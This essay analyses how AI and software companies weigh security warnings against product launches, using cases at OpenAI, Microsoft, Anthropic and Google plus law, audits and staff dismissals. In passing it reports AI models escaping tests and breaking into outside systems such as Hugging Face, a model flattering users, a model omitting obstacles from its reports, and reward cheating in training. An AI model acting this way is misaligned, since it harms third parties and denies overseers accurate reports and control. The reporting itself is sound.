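Publicity fits the Recall case best. Microsoft changed its plans within two weeks of Beaumont's findings, after a review process and a chief executive's instruction had failed to stop the announcement. Publicity also helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update so quickly, since users were sharing examples of the flattery online. But the public didn't know about GPT-6.1's faults before OpenAI announced them, so a company can act on a flaw without publicity about that flaw. Publicity about the company may have been enough, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while its earlier incidents were getting intense attention, and another would have been especially embarrassing.

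Measurement also seems to help. In 2025, OpenAI had no release test for flattery and overruled the people who noticed something wrong. In 2026, it had test results on permission and honest reporting, and it gave up a launch because of them. But the models, the dangers and the amount of outside scrutiny had also changed. Measuring a weakness also doesn't ensure that a company will fix it before release. OpenAI knew GPT-6.2 omitted obstacles more often and released it anyway, presumably because it judged the weakness tolerable.

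There is less evidence on written thresholds. Nadella's instruction was a principle, and engineers who thought Recall was secure enough could have sincerely believed they were following it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more specific levels. GPT-6.2 reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with its strongest safeguards so far, limiting the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small approved group. The threshold led to restrictions on the release but didn't prevent it. Jain's "bar" stopped GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell whether it was a written number or the judgement of the people who made the decision.

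The idea that companies fix whatever would hurt them explains these decisions least well. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to stop a foreign government from copying its research, since the theft would cost it some of its lead, one of its most valuable assets. By employees' accounts, it still left wide access in place for years. The potential harm was large but uncertain, and nobody could say when it would come or prove afterwards that a particular permission had caused it. Restricting access would have slowed research noticeably within days.

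The original list left out a factor that fits several of the cases, which is whether the company could remove the risky part and still have something to offer. Microsoft could sell its computers without Recall, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement for GPT-6.1. By contrast, postponing the tests at OpenAI would have held up everything that depended on their results. An easy alternative doesn't guarantee caution, however, since OpenAI could have kept the old GPT-4o.

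### The decisions nobody hears about

A pattern in six decisions is weak evidence, and these six aren't a fair sample. When a launch goes badly, reporters look for people who warned against it. They seldom write about a warning when the company quietly fixed the flaw before release or when the predicted disaster never happened.

Suppose a company receives 200 security warnings in a year. It fixes 160 of the problems before release and overrules the other 40. Four of those 40 lead to a serious incident. The press learns about all four, one of the harmless overruled warnings, and two of the fixes.

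| | What happened | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before release | 160 | 2 |
| Overruled, no incident | 36 | 1 |
| Overruled, serious incident | 4 | 4 |
| Share of warnings overruled | 20% | 71% |
| Share of overruled warnings that led to an incident | 10% | 80% |

In this invented example, the company acts on four out of five warnings from its security staff, and nine out of ten of the warnings it overrules come to nothing. Someone who read only the news reports would conclude that it usually overrules its security staff and usually regrets it. The real proportions at OpenAI or Microsoft could be better or worse, and outsiders can't work them out from news reports.

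The company may have been wrong to overrule the 40 warnings, even though only four were followed by incidents. If each incident cost $25 million, heeding the warnings would have prevented $100 million of harm. At $1 million per delay, heeding all 40 would have cost $40 million, so overruling them was a bad policy. At $4 million per delay, it would have cost $160 million, so overruling them was cheaper, though the four incidents would have produced the same headlines.

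Leaks add another distortion, because employees who felt ignored have a strong reason to send messages to a newspaper, while those who think their company handled a warning well have little. Companies publicise decisions that make them look careful. The public therefore hears about bad decisions mostly from critics and good ones mostly from chief executives and spokespeople, and neither group has much reason to mention ordinary cases.

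The focus on OpenAI may also partly reflect how much attention the company gets. DT Next reports a claim that OpenAI's models have been involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents, but also notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, blamed very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI, but added that other AI companies weren't much better. In late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records. OpenAI may have the weakest security of these companies, the most talkative employees or the most reporters watching it,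 and a count of published incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

A fairer comparison would look at the warnings before the outcomes. Someone with access to a company's records could pick 100 warnings at random from a past year, hide the outcomes, and ask both product and security engineers to judge whether the decision on each warning was sensible given what people knew at the time.

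## Who can stop a launch, and what reduces the conflict

Companies differ in who decides when the security team wants to hold back the email assistant and the product team wants to release it. In some, the security team can only give advice. In others, it can veto any release. A third option is for a named person to sign a risk acceptance.

### Advice, a veto or a signature

Suppose the security team can only advise, and it recommends waiting a quarter for a redesign that stops strangers' emails from extracting files. The advice may persuade the product manager if she didn't know about the attack. If she did know, she will probably release the feature anyway, because the delay would cost $10 million and a leak would mostly harm other people. She faces no penalty for overruling the advice, and there may be no record that she did.

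A veto gives the final decision to a security engineer, whose own incentives may lead her to block too much. The product team may then look for ways around her. Under GitLab's draft scoring rules, for example, the team could keep the assistant just below a critical rating by announcing the launch quietly. It could also call the first release an experiment for fifty employees, then add a few hundred users at a time without asking for another review.

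A review board can veto only the launches brought to it, and Microsoft once bypassed the board it shared with OpenAI. In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described this joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, 2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

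A veto can do some good even if nobody uses it. A product team that knows it will need approval has a reason to ask about a design early, while it is still easy to change.

Under risk acceptance, a director could sign for the assistant's weakness and let it ship. This works well for one large decision, because the director has to say which risk the company is taking. It works less well when signing becomes a habit. Suppose the director signs 40 acceptances in a year, each for a weakness with an independent 2% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is

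1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

Each decision may have been sensible, but nobody decided to accept a 55% chance. The company could reduce the problem by making every acceptance expire after six months and showing the director the running total before each new signature. It would also need to name a new owner when the current one changes jobs.

Reviewers can also undermine automated checks by routinely dismissing their warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

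Advice can supply missing information, a sign-off can settle how much risk the company will tolerate, and a veto can end an argument about one launch. None of these changes what the teams are rewarded for, so even after a veto, the next argument is just as likely.

### Who approves a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

For OpenAI's most dangerous models, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards but only makes recommendations. The group bases these partly on a report about how well the safeguards work, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

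The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power comes from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also describes earlier checks. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. Reviewing a model before employees rely on it should make objections easier to act on, just as a design review does for the email assistant. However, OpenAI says only that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so an outsider can't tell which decisions reach them.

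An advisory group also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve the risk reports on its models, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some of them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust also gets regular briefings. These changes give it better information and make it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling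 officer, which could help a worried engineer whose manager wants to launch.

These procedures wouldn't cover an email assistant that leaks a price list. For a feature like that, the outcome depends much more on the engineers and managers who build it and on what they find easy to do.

### Security engineers in product teams

A company can place a security engineer in the product team from the start, so that she attends planning meetings and sees the roadmap. When someone proposes letting the assistant answer customer emails, she can ask who else can write to that inbox. The team might then decide during design that a person must approve every attachment.

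Writing the threat model together mostly gives each team information it lacks. The security engineer learns that the first release goes to fifty employees, and the product engineers learn how a hostile email works. It can also help the teams agree on which attacks the assistant must withstand.

A security engineer's incentives depend on who reviews her work. She may become reluctant to delay a launch if the product manager writes her performance review. If the head of security writes it, she stays more independent, but the product team may see her as an outsider. Microsoft has tried to balance the two approaches since 2024 by appointing deputy chief information security officers for its main product groups.

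There are also too few security engineers to place one in every product team. A company with 40 product teams and eight security engineers could give each team only one day a week. Some companies therefore train a volunteer, often called a security champion, in each product team. The volunteer still has features to finish, so the training won't help much if the security work doesn't count towards promotion.

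The evidence for involving security early is encouraging but indirect. In the *2016 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of technical staff, the teams that were best at delivering software spent half as much time fixing security problems as the worst did. The report attributes this to the better teams making security part of their daily work. But those teams may also have been better managed, and the survey can't separate that effect from the effect of involving security early.

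### Safe defaults

A company can also make the safe option so easy that engineers choose it without caring about security. Suppose the company writes a shared program that every AI feature must use to send email. The program blocks attachments to outsiders unless an engineer requests an exception. The assistant's product team gets this protection automatically and has to do extra work to remove it.

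A shared default partly avoids the problem of rewards, because it takes almost none of the product team's time away from features. It can also save the company engineering time. If 50 teams each spent two engineer-weeks building their own protection, the total would be 100 engineer-weeks. A shared version might take 20 engineer-weeks to build and half a day for each team to adopt, or about 25 engineer-weeks altogether.

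Google's Android provides some of the best evidence. Many serious flaws in older code come from mistakes in handling memory, and Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent most of these mistakes. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google report that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that engineers had to withdraw changes written in Rust, one of the safer languages, about a quarter as often as changes written in C++, and that the Rust changes spent 25% less time in code review.

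The safer choice therefore seems to have saved developers time, which may explain why the change lasted. These are Google's own figures, and the engineers or projects that adopted Rust may have differed from the others. Memory errors also have a remedy that almost always works, whereas a default can limit what the email assistant does after a prompt injection but can't stop the model from treating the injected text as instructions.

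*The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where marketing staff used AI coding tools to build a prototype that assembled videos. One tool recommended making the stored files publicly readable, on the grounds that every company did this. The team also nearly ran code that gave a service account (an account used by software) far more access than the task required. A person caught each problem in time.

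The team responded by loading a file of security rules into every coding session. Because a coding agent can ignore its instructions, the team backed the rules with automatic checks in the development process. Koul and colleagues recommend checks that stop a deployment if they find an exposed password or excessive access, and starting new projects from templates with private storage and sign-in already set up. The team released the finished platform to 150 people during a hackathon. It didn't report how many flaws the earlier and later versions contained, so the account doesn't show how much the method reduced them.

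The AI companies have applied the same idea to their own computers. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engineers now have to arrange any connection they want, whereas before, connections stayed open unless someone remembered to close them.

Defaults have two main weaknesses: someone has to foresee the danger, and someone has to pay for a shared program that no single product team will get credit for. A default that blocks too much ordinary work will also lead to constant requests for exceptions, and approving them may become as routine as signing risk acceptances.

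### Stopping releases when the allowance runs out

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, used to have a similar dispute with product developers. Developers wanted to release changes often, while the reliability engineers knew that roughly 70% of outages came from changes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes their compromise, called an error budget.

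Product managers first agree how reliable a service must be. If the target for the email assistant is 99.9%, it may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time. Over 30 days, that is

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

The company's monitoring system measures the actual downtime, so neither team can choose the figure. Suppose a faulty release takes the assistant offline for 25 minutes on day 6, and another takes it offline for 20 minutes on day 15. The total is 45 minutes, so the budget has run out and ordinary releases stop. Under a sample policy that Google engineers published in 2018, the team may then release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If the company always counts the last 30 days, ordinary releases can resume on day 36, when the first outage drops out of the total.

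This changes the incentives of both teams. Careless developers lose their own releases, so they have a reason to test more. The reliability engineers have agreed that 43 minutes of downtime is acceptable, so they can't object to a release just because it might cause five. Both teams are also answering the same question. The book describes what Google did and why, but it doesn't compare similar teams with and without a budget.

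This arrangement works less well for attacks. If the assistant handles 1,000,000 emails a month and the company allows it to fail on 0.1% of them, its budget is 1,000 failures. If the failures are random, most will be late or clumsy replies, and the harm will be roughly proportional to their number. But an attacker needs only one failure to steal the price list, and because that theft would use just a thousandth of the budget, it would not stop releases.

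An outage is also obvious within minutes, while a theft may stay hidden for months, during which the budget looks untouched. Last month's random failures are a fairly good guide to next month's, but a month without an attack is a much worse one, because an attacker may be waiting for a more useful feature. An attacker who knew the rule could also cause failures on purpose to stop the company's releases.

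A budget could still work for security tasks that a company can count, such as overdue repairs. The company might allow the product team 100 flaw-days a quarter, with each serious flaw using one for every day it stays open. Four flaws open for 25 days each would use up the allowance, and the team would then have to repair them before adding features. As with bonuses for closed tickets, somebody outside the product team would have to rate the flaws, and the team could still stay within its allowance by not looking for them.

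Anthropic stopped work in a similar way in April 2026, though without an allowance agreed in advance. Its engineers were creating training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, asked the owners to test and repair their environments, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. An agreed limit on faulty environments might have triggered the freeze sooner and without a special decision by management.

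### Microsoft puts security first, twice

In January 2002, after several damaging attacks on Microsoft's software, Bill Gates told all staff that when security conflicted with new features, "we need to choose security". Microsoft paused new work on Windows for weeks while thousands of engineers took security training and searched their code for flaws. The development process that Lipner and Howard describe grew out of this effort. They report fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 than for Windows 2000 over comparable periods.

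The priority didn't last, at least in Microsoft's cloud business. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including those of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry specialists, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The attackers had used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and Microsoft still didn't know how they had got it. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

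The board thought Microsoft had drifted from Gates's instruction. It suggested that the company's leaders consider postponing new cloud features until they had substantially improved security. Satya Nadella gave his order to choose security about a month after the board published its report.

Unlike Gates's memo, the 2024 drive raised the reward for protection. From July 2024, security was to determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review. Making only part of the bonus depend on security fits Holmström's advice about measures that luck can distort.

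The amounts may still be too small to matter much to an executive. Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63% to about $79 million, mostly because of stock awards. An executive whose pay depends mainly on the share price has a strong reason to care about growth.

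In a September 2024 progress report, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security and had removed 730,000 unused applications from its systems. By April 2025, it considered five of its 28 security objectives nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. These figures come from Microsoft, and they mostly count work done without showing how many attacks it prevented. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete, though one attack can't show that the security drive failed.

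Outside oversight has also weakened. In January 2025, the US government dismissed the board's members, so the people who had recommended the overhaul couldn't check whether it had happened.

Leaders can settle a conflict over priorities by giving an order, for as long as they keep paying attention. But as the announcement of Recall showed, engineers can't determine from such an order whether a particular design is safe.

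### Moving engineers and raising bounties in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI changed what their engineers worked on, rather than only giving them instructions. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort because it thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work to help, and product teams paused most new features.

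Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This gave people a reason to finish, since they could not simply wait for a fixed end date. The move also addressed the ten-week problem described earlier, because managers had stopped asking for most of the features that would have competed with repairs.

But giving people time and a reason to fix problems didn't ensure that they looked in the right places. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests run by another company, where someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic later acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

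OpenAI made a similar change in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters reported (in the article republished by NDTV) that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. The figure comes from one unnamed person. Production engineers usually keep existing systems running, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, may not have taken people away from new features.

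Thibault Sottiaux, who made the change, oversees product development and recently took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. An executive with both duties has to deal with the consequences of delays and break-ins, so he may make better choices than two executives who are each responsible for one. He could also neglect security when a product is late, and nobody of equal rank would have the job of objecting.

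On 3 November, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". According to a company post that Mediafax (2026) reproduces, it will work with Cathedral Systems, the startup that said it had broken into Anthropic the month before. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its bug bounties for critical flaws and now offers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional findings. It made the announcement after Reuters asked the company about employees' security complaints.

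Larger bounties can attract people who previously had better uses for their time. Suppose a researcher who spends 500 hours looking for an exceptional flaw has a 20% chance of finding one. The researcher can expect to earn $2.60 an hour if the bounty is $6,500, the amount OpenAI paid Hacktron, and $68.80 an hour if it is $172,000. With the larger bounty, OpenAI would learn about more flaws, and might learn about them before criminals did.

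Bounties mostly find flaws in products that customers already use, so they come too late to settle an argument about a launch. They also don't shorten the queue that delayed Patrick Wardle's report. If OpenAI gets four times as many reports but has the same number of people to read them, a serious report could wait longer.

### What laws can change

Laws can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, has been in force since December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when most other duties start, they will also have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and provide security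 updates, usually for at least five years.

The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $2 billion could therefore be fined up to $50 million. If the email assistant's maker expected a 20% chance of a fine that size, releasing early would cost it another $10 million on average. Adding its $5 million share of the harm brings the total to $15 million, more than the $10 million cost of waiting.

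The Act may apply less clearly to an AI assistant than to ordinary software. It probably covers an assistant that people install, along with the remote service the assistant needs to work, but it may not cover a service that people use only through a browser. Companies will also have a financial reason to join Thacker and Miessler's disagreement about the word "vulnerability", because whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability" or just the way a language model behaves could affect who pays a fine.

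California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but publication doesn't give them a say in a release.

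California is also using older laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Bonta wants OpenAI to bear a larger share of the harm in the earlier calculation.

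According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking for payment and for a court order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. No court has tested the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a statement in which OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

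### What outside auditors can see

Illinois has passed an audit law, and members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. So far, the national arrangement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

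The accord may have had some effect anyway. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to the accord. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

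thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Under the new terms, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

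Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Anthropic has promised METR's staff "employee-like access" but excludes some subjects, such as the internal design of its models.

Auditors are most useful when the company and the public have different information, and they can check whether a test measures what the company claims. They face less pressure from launch dates than employees do, though an auditor that wants to be hired again may still avoid upsetting the client. The published terms don't let any of these four organisations stop a release, so their findings are also advisory.

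### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders also said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it usually keeps employment matters private.

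The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that managers told him verbally, without giving details, that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was part of his job. He had also warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models were thinking, and he believed those warnings were the real reason he was fired.

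*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR, and asked to see the employees' messages to him on Signal, a private messaging service. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them.

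Korbak considers disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

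Outsiders can't judge these accounts without seeing what the investigation found. OpenAI may have evidence it doesn't want to publish, and it's hard for an employee to prove what disappearing messages contained. The researchers say they never got a written explanation, so they can't answer the accusation in detail.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. The three wrote in their letter, covered by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside auditors, and OpenAI signed the agreements with its four assessors about five weeks later. The agreements address that concern, but an auditor will learn less from staff who think they could be fired for talking.

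California's 2026 law bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who manage the most serious safety risks and who report a substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

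The protection has gaps. An outside nonprofit isn't on the list, so an employee who tells METR too much may have to rely on other laws. A product engineer worried about the email assistant's price list probably isn't protected by this law either, because a leaked price list is not a catastrophe. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. Under such rules, OpenAI could still dismiss someone who leaked its designs, but its staff would know in advance which conversations with auditors were part of their work.
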